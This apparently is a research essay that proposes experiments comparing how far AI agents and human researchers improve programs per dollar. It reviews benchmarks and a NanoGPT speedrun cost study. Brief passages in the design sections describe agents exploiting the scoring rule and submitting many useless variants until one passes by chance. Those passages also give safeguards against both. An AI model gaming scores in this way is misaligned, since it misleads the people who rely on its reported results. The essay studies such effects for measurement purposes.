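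One way to separate the two is to give a fresh agent a list of everything earlier agents tried and forbid it to reuse those ideas. An agent held back only by habit should then find other ideas that work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which two agents worked for two weeks on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. In one phase the company required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

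The same project also provides informal evidence about starting points. The agents kept making progress after people in the contest published better methods, which the agents then combined and tuned. That fits limited reach, since people's discoveries gave the agents something new to work on. But the evidence is weak because the agents could read and copy the human work, the harness changed between phases, and staff stepped in about 100 times.

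The comparison can also test the assumption that one discovery does not open up others. In the apple-picking model, a program ends with 35.6% of the improvements whether people or agents work on it first. If people's breakthroughs create new settings for agents to tune, the programs that people worked on first should end up ahead.

### Arms that separate the remaining explanations

A low yield for agents on agent-made programs could still come from habit, a bad harness or too few experiments. Adding arms to the test would help tell these explanations apart.

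The test can compare one $10,000 run with four separate $2,500 runs that start from the same program, as in the *EdgeBench* and *Fork-and-Flush* tests. Better results from the long run suggest that the agent learns during the run, while better results from the short runs suggest that it gets stuck.

Limited reach complicates this. In the apple-picking example, each short run gains 7.9 points and the long run gains 17.3, but the combined improvements from the four short runs also gain 17.3 because they only partly overlap. Experimenters should therefore score both the best short-run program and one that merges the improvements from all four.

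They also need a fair way to pick the best short run. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that extra parallel attempts helped less than they could have, because agents had trouble choosing among their own answers. The experiment should select the run using a practice score that the agents can see, then measure the result with a separate hidden score.

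A relay would test the harness more directly. Four agents with $2,500 each work one after another, and each receives its predecessor's files but not the chat history. If the relay keeps improving the program past the point where a single long run stalls, the stall came from how the harness handles memory.

Another group of agents gets the same model budget and four times the experiment compute. With ρ = −0.4, equal weights and agent labour as cheap as in the scarce-inputs example, progress should be about 2.5 times as fast. If the agents have run out of discoveries they can make, the extra compute should make almost no difference. A direct test is worth paying for because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict.

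In the main comparison, workers can split their budget between thinking and experiments as they like, so a shortage of experiments should matter only if they split it badly or run out of time. The extra arm would detect a bad split, and a later deadline would show whether they had too little time.

Agents built on a second model family, from another developer, try to improve the first model's finished programs. In the example, the second model will add only 0.24 points if it can reach the same fifth of the possible improvements as the first, but 15.9 points if it can reach a different fifth, chosen independently.

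The true figure may be closer to the lower one. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models on the same small training contest. It found that almost every model came up with the same winning ideas, and that the models differed mainly in how well they ran experiments and interpreted noisy results.

If a newer model raised the agents' reach from 0.2 to 0.3, spending $22,000 on it should add 10.1 points to the old agents' program and 23.8 to the matching human one. On the shared-stock account, it should add the same amount to both, because a better model simply does more for each dollar. The experimenters would need to keep the finished programs private until this test, or the new model might learn the improvements in training.

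METR says an experiment comparing people with and without AI help would be hard to organise but very informative. The apple-picking model gives a benchmark for it. If a person and an agent start from the human program and split $22,000 optimally without helping each other, they should find 21.6 points. A team that clearly beats this is gaining something from working together.

One group of teams working on the agents' program should limit the person to an hour of advice a day, to test whether the agents stalled because of poor direction.

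### Choosing the problem and making the starting programs

METR gives eight criteria for a problem and starting point:

- The work resembles research at leading AI companies.
- One well-defined number measures the result.
- Progress has been fairly regular.
- Data exist on how much progress human effort buys.
- Checking a result is cheap.
- Agents have not already done much of the work behind the starting program.
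- The agent does not know about later improvements.
- Its developer has not trained it on the problem.

Half of the programs in the matched-start comparison, by design, do not meet the sixth criterion. The seventh criterion favours a recent starting point, because a model may have memorised what came after an old one. However, recent public programs are more likely to contain agents' work.

A brand-new private problem would avoid this conflict but could bias the test towards agents. Early progress on a new problem often comes from applying known techniques. METR based its own runs on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and estimates that each 1% speedup in the contest cost about $200 in labour early on and $2,500 later. Agents know a great many published techniques, so their results on a new problem might overstate their research ability.

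A compromise is to start from a recent public program that people have already worked hard on, and to make all further improvements in private. METR (2026) recommends public leaderboards as a source of such problems because they record cumulative human progress. The shared starting program may already include some work by agents, which would reduce what agents can add in every arm.

The agents' programs should come from runs that have reached a plateau, and people must have enough money to match those programs' scores. In the apple-picking example, people need $22,000 to do this. With only $10,000, they reach 9.5%, a score the agents pass after about $3,200. If the programs are matched at that score, the agents still have about half of their supply left, and with another $10,000 they gain 9.1 points on their own program, compared with 15.6 on the human one. The effect is still visible but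 much smaller than it is when the programs are matched at the plateau.

METR's estimates imply that people catch up with AI on the speedrun within about $3,300 of spending, so a budget of $10,000 each would be enough for the models it tested. The catch-up point may be higher for newer models, and a small pilot should check it before anyone hires people.

One human program and one agent program are too few, because an oddity in either could explain the result. Eight agents and eight people should therefore each start from the common program with a budget of $10,000. The experimenters save every version and pair each agent's final program with a version from one of the human runs, chosen to have the same score.

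Before the experimenters match the programs, an expert who does not know who wrote each one should also remove unnecessary components and any changes that exploit the scoring rule. The experimenters should then measure the scores again. Prime Intellect found that its agents kept adding components and rarely removed any, and that one thorough round of pruning cut about 20 steps from the best result. A new worker could easily make the same gain, which would make the agents' program seem to have more room for improvement than it does. Changes that exploit the scoring rule raise a program's score without improving the program.

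### Budgets, instructions and scoring

Agents should do separate runs with budgets of $1,250, $2,500, $5,000 and $10,000. Each budget is double the last, so the results would show whether gains per doubling shrink, stay the same or grow. Measuring a single $10,000 run as it reaches each of those spending levels would be cheaper, but it might not give the same curve.

A separate run at each budget would be too expensive with people, and nobody can tackle the same program twice without remembering it. Each person would therefore do one $10,000 run, and the experimenters would score the version saved at each doubling of spending. They would score the agents' $10,000 runs the same way to make the comparison fair. Comparing those scores with the agents' separate runs at each budget would show how much using one long run changes the results.

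*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether telling agents their budget, as METR recommends, helps them. In 5,835 runs, two small open models repaired short programs under various spending rules. At the middle spending cap, agents that knew their budget solved 2.8 percentage points fewer tasks than agents that saw an irrelevant sentence of similar length (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7). The irrelevant sentence raised the share of tasks solved by 7.2 points compared with no added sentence.

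The middle cap was only about 1,500 tokens on most of the tasks, so the finding may not apply to runs that last five days. But it is a good reason to keep the agents' instructions as similar as possible across arms, including in length. Telling everyone the budget still makes sense, since people will plan around it.

The experiment could copy how *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for agents that train AI models, enforces a budget. Each paid service checks the remaining balance before it starts work, and a training run stops when the money runs out. The agent can look up its balance at any time, and experimenters can change the total without changing anything else. The harness should also prompt agents to continue if they stop early, and every chart should show money spent instead of money granted.

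Workers need practice scores, but the final score must use random seeds and data they have not seen. Prime Intellect required each new record to pass eight training runs on fixed seeds, by a margin that a useless change would reach by luck about one time in a thousand. An agent that submitted 500 useless variants to a test like that would have a 39% chance of passing at least once. Using fresh seeds for the final score removes most of the advantage of making many attempts.

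Final scoring would be cheap on a problem like the speedrun, where a training run takes under two minutes on eight chips. Forty repeats would use about ten chip-hours, or about $30 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour.

All agents and people should have the same access to information, with no internet. But hardly any researcher now programs without AI, so banning it would make the human results unrealistic. One solution is to give everyone the same coding agent to carry out instructions, as Jaffe and Sherburn did.

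### Repeats and cost

If runs vary by 36% of their average, about five runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the agents' yield. Small samples require slightly more runs, so eight per group leaves some margin. Every run must continue to the end. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and extended the best one if it looked promising after 24 hours. That is a sensible way to see how far a model can get, but using it here would overstate the average return on the money.

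The short-run comparison can reuse the agents' separate $2,500 runs. Wang and colleagues estimate the expected best of several runs by taking every subset of that size from a larger pool and averaging the best scores. For example, if five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the average is 5.4 and the expected best of two is 7.1. Eight short runs contain 70 sets of four, but these sets overlap, so there are still only eight independent runs.

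| Part of the experiment | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eight agents and eight people from the common program, $10,000 each | 16 | $160,000 |
| Agents with smaller budgets, eight at each of three levels | 24 | $70,000 |
| Each of the 16 matched programs to a fresh agent and a fresh person | 32 | $320,000 |
| Relay of agents with cleared histories | 8 | $80,000 |
| Four times the experiments, with a control group, on agent-made programs | 16 | $88,000 |
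| Second model family on all matched programs | 16 | $160,000 |
| Newer model on all matched programs | 16 | $160,000 |
| Human-agent teams on all matched programs | 16 | $160,000 |
| Total | 144 | $1,198,000 |

In the arm with extra experiments, each run has four times the usual experiments and costs $8,500, assuming that $500 of a normal $2,500 run goes to the model and $2,000 to experiments. Pilots, staff and final scoring would add to the total.

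The first three rows are the core of the test and cost $550,000. Without fresh people in the third row, they would cost $390,000 and still show whether agents do worse after other agents, but not whether the agent-made programs are harder for everyone.

Recruiting enough people may be harder than funding the test. The full design needs 40 people for up to 67 hours each at METR's assumed wage, but METR counted only 38 contributors in the speedrun's entire history, ten of whom made 90% of the progress. Most recruits would be new to the contest, so their early progress would partly reflect how fast they learn the program.

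### Readings to fix in advance

The main result is a ratio for agents, their average gain on agent-made programs divided by their average gain on matched human-made ones. The same ratio for people serves as a control. Limited reach gives 0.015 for agents and 1 for people in the example, and a shared stock gives 1 for both. Before the runs start, the experimenters could commit to the following readings:

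- **The agents' ratio is below 0.5 and the people's is above 0.8.** Earlier agent work has used up what agents can find but not what people can find. The other arms then decide between limited reach, habit and a poor harness.
- **Both ratios are above 0.8.** History makes little difference. A shared stock, attempts from scratch and scarce experiments remain possible, and the size of the gains and the arm with extra experiments should separate them.
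- **Both ratios are below 0.5.** The agent-made programs are harder for everyone to improve. Tangled code or an inflated starting score would be the first things to check.
- **Anything else.** The result is unclear, and the experimenters should report it that way.

Each reading should also require a confidence interval that supports it. If the ratio were 0.4, for example, an interval from 0.1 to 1.2 would be too wide to support any one reading.

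Nabi and colleagues show how to make such commitments credible. Before collecting the data for their main comparison, they wrote down what they would compare and the smallest effect they considered meaningful, 10 percentage points. They also logged every later change, including one they had to make because their original rule for setting budgets left seven of 11 practice tasks without enough money for a single model call. A pilot would catch similar mistakes here while they are still easy to fix.

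### The experiments Ho and Whitfill propose

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill ask whether AI research could keep accelerating without more computing. This is hard to answer from past data, partly because ideas spread between companies and fields, so nobody knows how much effort went into a given advance. They suggest three kinds of experiment.

One experiment would measure how much of the progress in AI software comes from better data rather than better algorithms. If most of it comes from data, that would suggest a rapid acceleration is less likely. Another would give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and count the improvements they find. The last would check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, since researchers would then need less computing power.

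Ho and Whitfill's random compute budgets closely resemble the arm with extra experiments. The main difference is that their experiments do not vary who does the research or who produced the starting program. They could show that compute limits progress, but not whether agents run out of discoveries sooner than people. The matched-start comparison could show the latter but, unlike their experiments, would provide little evidence about data or about whether improvements work at larger scale.

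Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to settle the debate, since the models used to interpret them may be wrong. They also note that testing an idea at the largest scale takes as much computing as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that the proposals would add much to existing machine-learning research and suggested studying what stops AI from doing the real tasks involved. A similar objection applies to the matched-start comparison, because speeding up one small program is only a fraction of what researchers do.

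### Limits of the design

A result would apply only to one problem and one generation of models. An agent might have a low ratio on training algorithms and a high one on chip programs, where tests are quicker and there may be more small improvements to find. The arm with a newer model would show how fast the result changes, but generalizing to AI research as a whole would require testing several problems.

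A contest on small problems may also miss the most important discoveries. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past research and some small tests, which found that the largest advances in algorithms needed a lot of computing to develop and validate, and were not simply scaled-up versions of ideas that had worked in small models. A contest with two-minute training runs could therefore be misleading about what either worker can achieve at the frontier.

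The test doesn't work for research without a numerical score, because two half-finished theories, or two partial explanations of a disease, have no common scale on which to match them. Expert judges could rate them, but people and agents may leave behind different kinds of partial progress. If a judge valued one kind more highly, that preference would make the starting points unequal before the second stage began.

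## Experiments that vary the budget of agents and people

Experiments so far have been simpler than the matched-start comparison. Agents and people work on the same problem from the same starting point, and the experimenters compare their scores as the time limit grows, which can show whether one group overtakes the other. But most of these studies give both groups the same number of hours instead of the same number of dollars, and an hour of an agent's work usually costs far less than an hour of a person's.

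### Agents against people

RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks that METR published in 2024, gave the first clear evidence of experts overtaking agents as the time budget grows. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With a two-hour budget, agents built on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview scored four times as high as the experts, but the experts were ahead with longer budgets.

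The agents had not hit a ceiling, though. A single run usually levelled off, but the best score kept rising as the number of separate runs grew. Joel Becker and a co-author (2026) recall in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that METR's staff expected these gains to start flattening, but they never quite did. The repeated-attempts account predicts steady gains from extra runs, which are also evidence against a low limit on what those agents could reach.

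*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used tasks that take an expert several days: reproducing the experiments in published AI papers by writing all the code from scratch. Eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning took part. On three papers, the best of three human attempts at each paper averaged 41.4% of the marks after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. The model led early on, but it barely improved after its first hour and fell behind after about 24 hours.

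The comparison favoured the people in some ways. After the first week, only the best of the three human attempts at each paper continued, while the line for o1 is an average of three runs. The people could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

The point where the curves cross in dollars is less clear. Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour run of o1 cost about $400 in model fees, so a 36-hour run probably cost about $1,200. At METR's assumed wage, $1,200 buys eight hours of human work, at which point people were still behind. By the time they overtook o1, their work would have cost about $3,600 per person, and nobody tested o1 with that much money. A crossing still seems likely, because tripling o1's time limit from 12 to 36 hours raised its average score across all 20 papers only from 24.4% to 26.0%, an elasticity of about 0.06.

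The harness made a bigger difference than the extra time. When o1 could stop at any time, it scored 13.2% with a 12-hour limit. A harness that kept it working and prompted it to work in small steps raised this to 24.4%. The same change lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%.

Crossing curves do not by themselves show that agents' returns fall faster than people's. People in PaperBench improved slowly at first, perhaps because they were reading the paper. Suppose an agent gains one point an hour from the start, while a person reads for 12 hours and then gains two points an hour. The person catches up after 24 hours, even though neither has diminishing returns once work begins.

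The flat line for o1 is better evidence. It fits limited reach, but the agent also couldn't see the marking scheme, so it may have lacked the feedback it needed to improve. People kept improving with nearly the same instructions, which suggests that missing feedback is at most part of the explanation.

Newer models score much higher. The Decoder reports a PaperBench score of 93 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, the highest in Alibaba's comparison. If that score is for the full benchmark, the model is far above what people reached in 48 hours, and they no longer overtake it in that time. But the score may be for an easier version that marks only the code, on which o1 already scored 43.4%, so the comparison with people is loose. The 2024 papers and much of their code are also online, so newer models may have seen them in training.

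The longest comparison used a two-week programming contest that the Japanese company AtCoder ran in 2022. Contestants wrote programs that built rectangles from dots on a grid, and nobody knew the best possible score. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each made five separate 24-hour attempts, and a harness resumed the session if the agent stopped early. Both agents' scores rose quickly for a few hours and had levelled off by the end of the day. The leading human contestants started more slowly, kept improving for days and finished far ahead. Only the people beat the Elo line for repeated sampling.

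This is the best evidence that people learn during long projects in a way that agents don't, but it has serious weaknesses. It comes from one problem, with five runs per agent. The human groups were the top 10 and top 50 in the final standings. This exaggerates late improvement, because anyone who led on the first day and then stalled would have dropped out of those groups. Selecting people by their scores after the first day would have been fairer.

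The budgets did not match either. An agent run used up to 100 million tokens. At the November 2026 price of a leading model, that many tokens would cost between $800 and $4,000, depending on the split between tokens read and written. A contestant who worked for 40 hours would cost $6,000 at METR's wage, but contest records do not include how long people worked, only when they submitted programs. The agents' progress flattened early even though they may have seen solutions to the 2022 problem in training.

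### Did the agents get enough labour?

Becker and a co-author argue that many benchmarks understate what AI can do because they give agents too little labour. They consider labour adequate when an agent can spend until its score stops rising or, where cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would on the same task.

The objection is strong for RE-Bench, because extra runs were still raising the agents' best score. It also applies to WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. Its creator estimates that each task would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in labour, while agents spend at most a few dollars.

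In PaperBench, people had 48 hours and most agent runs had 12. The difference in time does not explain why o1 lost, since it hardly improved when given 36 hours. Becker and a co-author accept that early 2025 models stopped improving much after a few hours, but expect April 2026 models to make better use of a larger budget. In the two-week contest, people had 14 times as long as the agents. The agents' results had already levelled off, so another day in the same harness would probably have added little, but a harness that cleared their histories or let them work as a team might have done better.

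Agents often stop before using all the time they are allowed. On PostTrainBench, where they have ten hours to improve a small language model, several models stopped after two to four hours on average, and longer runs tended to score higher. Zheng and colleagues found that 77% of runs in a public set of long software tasks ended before the deadline. In their own runs on research-engineering tasks, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically stopped after a fifth of the time allowed. Those two models ranked last for improvement per hour allowed, but first and second for improvement per hour worked.

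Restarting agents whenever they quit added 4.4 points out of 100 on the research tasks and 3.5 on the software tasks. But taking time from a run that was still working and giving it to a new run lowered scores by five to six points. Like the *EdgeBench* result, this suggests that agents learn something during a run.

*AutoDataBench* (2026) directly tests the objection. Agents had to write training tasks for another model, normally within 45 minutes. When the model Kimi K3 had 180 minutes for the same 24 assignments, its average score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, so a test at 45 minutes alone would have badly underestimated it. The agent used the extra time mainly to get the difficulty of its tasks right. If spending grew in proportion to time, the elasticity was about 0.78, close to the invented human figure in the first section.

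*Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on 15 open research problems. On the same problem, agents that ran longer tended to produce worse submissions. However, the agents chose how long to work, and the slowest were also among the weakest, so this result is weak evidence of how a given agent would perform with more money.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied both the time limit and how much information the agent had about the task. One task was to estimate redshift, which astronomers use to work out distances to galaxies. For agents with no extra information, more time lowered the average R² from −0.43 to −0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. With somewhat more information, extra time raised it from −0.61 to −0.38. With the full method, every run matched the reference score, so extra time made no difference.

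These results fit the scarce-inputs account, with information as the missing input. A person who lacked the same information might have noticed that the approach was wrong, but the study did not include people.

### Which tasks gain from larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran six models in one harness on five benchmarks and added earlier data on computer security. They also compared one long run with ten short runs that together had the same budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them was right. The table gives average results for the five main benchmarks. The gains per tenfold increase are calculated from the published averages.

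| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
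| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Per tenfold increase in budget, scores rose almost as much on TerminalBench as on FrontierMath. The total gain on TerminalBench looks small only because its budget grew by just over a third, and all six models were still improving when the test stopped. Most models also kept improving on the security tasks up to the largest budgets.

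AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, thinks extra spending helps most where an agent can check its own work, as it can with code and mathematics. The results on the expert questions support this. The larger budget added 15.5 points when the harness showed models whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it didn't.

Even with that feedback, most failed runs ended because the model gave three equivalent answers in a row, at which point the harness stopped the run. This happened in about 86% of the failed runs on FrontierMath, 92% on Humanity's Last Exam and 99% on SWE-Bench Pro. In these runs, the models still had tokens left but had stopped producing new answers. This is consistent with either a limit on what the models can solve or a habit of returning to the same idea.

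The newest models gained less from splitting their budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run than with ten short ones, although that test had only 12 problems. The repeated-attempts account therefore seems to describe older models better than newer ones.

METR (2026) sees reason to think that new models make the largest difference at high spending, where they achieve scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. If a new model were only cheaper to use, its curve of score against spending would be the old one shifted to the left, and a single cost figure would describe the improvement.

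McFadyen and colleagues found the same pattern. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent runs solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks. They solved tasks within reach more consistently on five benchmarks, but used fewer tokens on only four.

A shared stock alone would produce only the sideways shift, so these results favour limited reach. However, a model with a 1% chance of solving a task has only about one chance in a thousand of solving it twice in five runs, so the test can't distinguish it from a model that could never solve the task.

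**How token use grows with task length.** AISI compared the time people need for 289 software and security tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long would need five to ten times as many tokens.

AISI also says that minute-long tasks take thousands of tokens and hour-long ones take millions. That is a much steeper rise than the exponent implies, so the exponent is best treated as provisional. The data also leave out tasks that no agent has solved, which probably need the most tokens.

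A fixed token limit therefore affects long tasks most. On security tasks, raising the limit twentyfold increased the length of task that leading models could reliably complete from about two hours to 14 hours, which is an elasticity of about 0.65. The larger limit also made progress between model generations look about 60% faster.

### Paying for a larger task or for a better chance

Spending on agents can rise because they do larger tasks or because they do more work on the same ones. Suppose a model completes a one-hour task for $3 and an eight-hour task for $24. A person would cost $150 for the first and $1,200 for the second, so the agent costs 2% as much in both cases. Spending has risen eightfold, but returns have not diminished, because the second task is eight times as large.

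Suppose that $3 gives the agent a 50% chance of completing the one-hour task, and $48 raises the chance to 60%. The extra $45 buys only ten percentage points, which is a diminishing return in the sense used here.

The distinction matters for forecasts because a company can raise its spending from 2% of the human cost to 100% only once. That is a fiftyfold increase, or fewer than six doublings, after which a person would be cheaper. If a better model can complete longer tasks while still costing 2% as much as a person, the company can gain in the same way again by raising its spending on those tasks.

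Real projects may fit this division less well than benchmark tasks do. Much of an engineer's work is finding out what the task is, and an agent without the context may explore many wrong versions of it. Its costs could then rise faster than the size of the project.

The hourly costs behind the sweet spots in the first section show how steeply returns can fall. On METR's chart, GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on tasks that take people 45 minutes, or about $10 per task. On tasks that take people two hours, it cost about $120 per hour of human work, or $240 per task. Spending 25 times as much per task therefore increased the length of tasks GPT-5 could complete by a factor of only 2.7, an elasticity of about 0.3. The most expensive agent, o3, cost $350 per hour of human work, nearly three times the human rate, on the longest tasks it could complete, which take people about an hour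 and a half.

The chart uses the older o1's prices for both models, so these dollar figures may be too high. But a uniform error in price would not change GPT-5's elasticity.

Typical successes cost much less than the chart's figures, which divide the maximum spending allowed per task by the length of task the agent completes half the time. That maximum has to cover the longest tasks in the set. In METR's data, successful GPT-5 runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Across leading models, successes near the limit of their ability cost about 3% as much as a person, a share that did not rise as the models improved. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete half the time doubled about every three months.

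These lower figures leave out the cost of failed runs, and agents probably succeed most often on tasks that are cheap for them. Still, both sets of estimates can be right, because an agent's successes can be cheap on average while the last tasks that extra spending brings within its reach are very expensive. The cost of those last tasks matters more to a manager deciding whether to raise the spending limit. Improvement at a constant share of human cost is more consistent with growth in the range of tasks agents can do than with ever more attempts.

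Company budgets now far exceed those in most of these tests. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, about 19 times a day's pay at METR's wage. A researcher can spread that money over many tasks, so such spending is not evidence that agents keep improving on one problem when given that much.

### Whether the crossing still appears

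AtCoder's annual world finals offer the closest comparison between model generations. In the open-ended division of the 2025 finals, an OpenAI model led for much of the ten-hour contest before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak overtook it. That December, an agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI won a four-hour contest against 804 people. The agent cost about $1,300 to run, more than twice what four hours of human work would cost at METR's wage. Sakana AI still described matching top experts on tasks that take several days as a goal.

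People did not catch up with OpenAI's system at the July 2026 finals, an open-ended contest that lasted two days. The organisers chose a problem they hoped would suit people. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) allowed one submission every five minutes and none overnight, which limited the advantage of submitting many versions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the system won easily. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

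In a year, the crossing point moved from under ten hours to over two days, if it still exists. The problems were different. The contests also gave agents and people equal time rather than equal money, so a larger computing budget could account for some of the change.

The other division of the 2026 finals bears on Cunningham's view that agents either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system failed several times on two very hard problems, then solved one after about three hours and the other later in the contest. The extra time clearly helped, so an agent's early failure at a task does not show that it can't do the task.

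Several results from late 2026 compare agents with finished human work. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Berkeley benchmark that removes the main contribution from a published paper's code and has an agent try to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of 48 tasks in five hours each. *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the same model beat experts' programs on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, with up to 12 hours for each.

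On the tasks where the agent won, any crossing must lie beyond what the experts spent on their versions. But these tests compare the agent with a single human result, so they don't show how much further the experts would have got with another week, or how quickly the agent's gains were shrinking. METR's NanoGPT runs estimate both curves, and they still gave a crossing in July 2026.

One AI model can also overtake another when both are given more time. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of scientific tasks after ten minutes and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%, but Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes. Between 20 and 60 minutes, Astra gained 2.0 percentage points, Fable 11.8 and Qwen3.8 Max 30.2. Fable finished with 67.1% solved at $7.90 a task, and Astra with 63.1% at $3.56. An early plateau therefore depends partly on the particular model and harness, so a test of one agent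 is weak evidence about agents in general.

Researchers who work with agents are harder to place on either curve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours speeding up a model-training script with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. A better AI model therefore seems to make people faster, an effect the apple-picking model leaves out. Because everyone in the pilot had AI help, it can't show whether people working alone would have overtaken an agent working alone.

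## A detailed cost study: the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time. The model has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about as many as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. A run ends when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls to 3.28 on text it was not trained on. Every program runs on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and contestants can change almost anything else. Record-holders publish their code, so the next contestant can start from it. The rules of *modded nanogpt*, the project that hosts the contest, require statistical evidence at the 1% level that a new program reaches the target.

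The first program took 45 minutes in May 2024. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts how contestants cut that to about 3 minutes by January 2025, made little progress until July, and then reached 2 minutes 20 seconds by the autumn. Record 78, in March 2026, took 85.56 seconds.

In July 2026 METR used the contest to compare what a dollar buys from AI agents and from people. The speedrun meets most of METR's criteria for a test problem, including that it resembles research at AI companies. For record 3, a contestant invented Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters, which was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

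### The human price of a 1% speedup

METR interviewed two contributors who together set about 30% of the records, and asked how long six of those records had taken.

| Record | Speedup | Hours of work | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

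The most expensive record cost about 14 times as much per 1% improvement as the cheapest. Record 43 was a one-line change taken from an existing paper. For record 58, the contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days of a Christmas break, and one worked. Both contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

To cover the other records, METR had an AI judge, Opus 4.6, read the code changes, discussion and logs for each one and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed. The judge estimated an average of 13 hours per record, or 10 hours per 1%. For the six records covered in the interviews, its total was 37% below the contributors' own estimate, so METR multiplied all the judge's estimates by 1.58. That gives about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

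The 14 hours from the interviews and the 16 from the judge are not independent estimates, because the correction makes the judge's total match the interviews on those six records. The price therefore depends on what two people remember about six records. The 95% interval for the correction runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which puts the price between $1,600 and $3,900. The judge was also unreliable on individual records. It estimated about seven hours for record 46, but the contributor, who had read nearly every relevant paper before making a small change, reported 40.

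On these estimates, all the human work up to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours and cost $250,000. The first $50,000 took the contest to about record 19, at roughly $200 for each 1% cut in training time. The other $200,000 cut the remaining time by 57%, equivalent to 84 successive 1% cuts at about $2,400 each.

Early progress cost little largely because other researchers had already developed the techniques it used. In an April 2026 study of the first 77 records, METR classified only one of the first 20, Muon, as an invention. The others imported or adapted published techniques. A third of the later records were inventions. Over the whole contest, imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times, which multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31 times.

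### Why the price stayed level

As the training time fell from about three minutes to a minute and a half, the effort needed for a further 1% speedup hardly changed. On the shared-stock account, if people work at a steady pace, that effort is proportional to A^β, where A is the program's speed. Speed doubled while the effort stayed nearly constant, so 2^β is about 1 and β is about zero. If β were 3.1, as Bloom and colleagues estimated for the American economy, the effort would have risen almost ninefold. At the Stockfish value of 0.476, it would have risen by 39%.

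The evidence makes a ninefold rise implausible, but a 39% rise could easily have gone undetected. The judge's estimates barely correlate with a record's size or its place in the sequence, so adding them up is much like assigning every record the same 20 hours. The effort needed for a given percentage gain therefore looks level mainly because each record kept bringing a similar percentage gain. If later records took longer because of failed experiments that left no trace in the code, the estimates would not reflect the increase. METR calls its conclusion about stable effort "very weak".

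Two things support it. The contributors said the same about their own work, and METR had told the judge to treat later records as changes to a more complicated program, which should have raised the judge's estimates for those records.

The judge also estimated that an invented change takes about eight times as much work per 1% as an imported one. Part of that difference came from the same instructions, in which METR told the judge which changes were inventions and that inventions probably took a lot of time to think of.

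The stock of ideas may have shrunk even though the price stayed level, because the contributors' better tools and intuitions could have compensated. Three of the six records also drew on published outside research that METR did not count as a cost, and without it the price might have risen. METR doubts that the price would stay level over a wider range.

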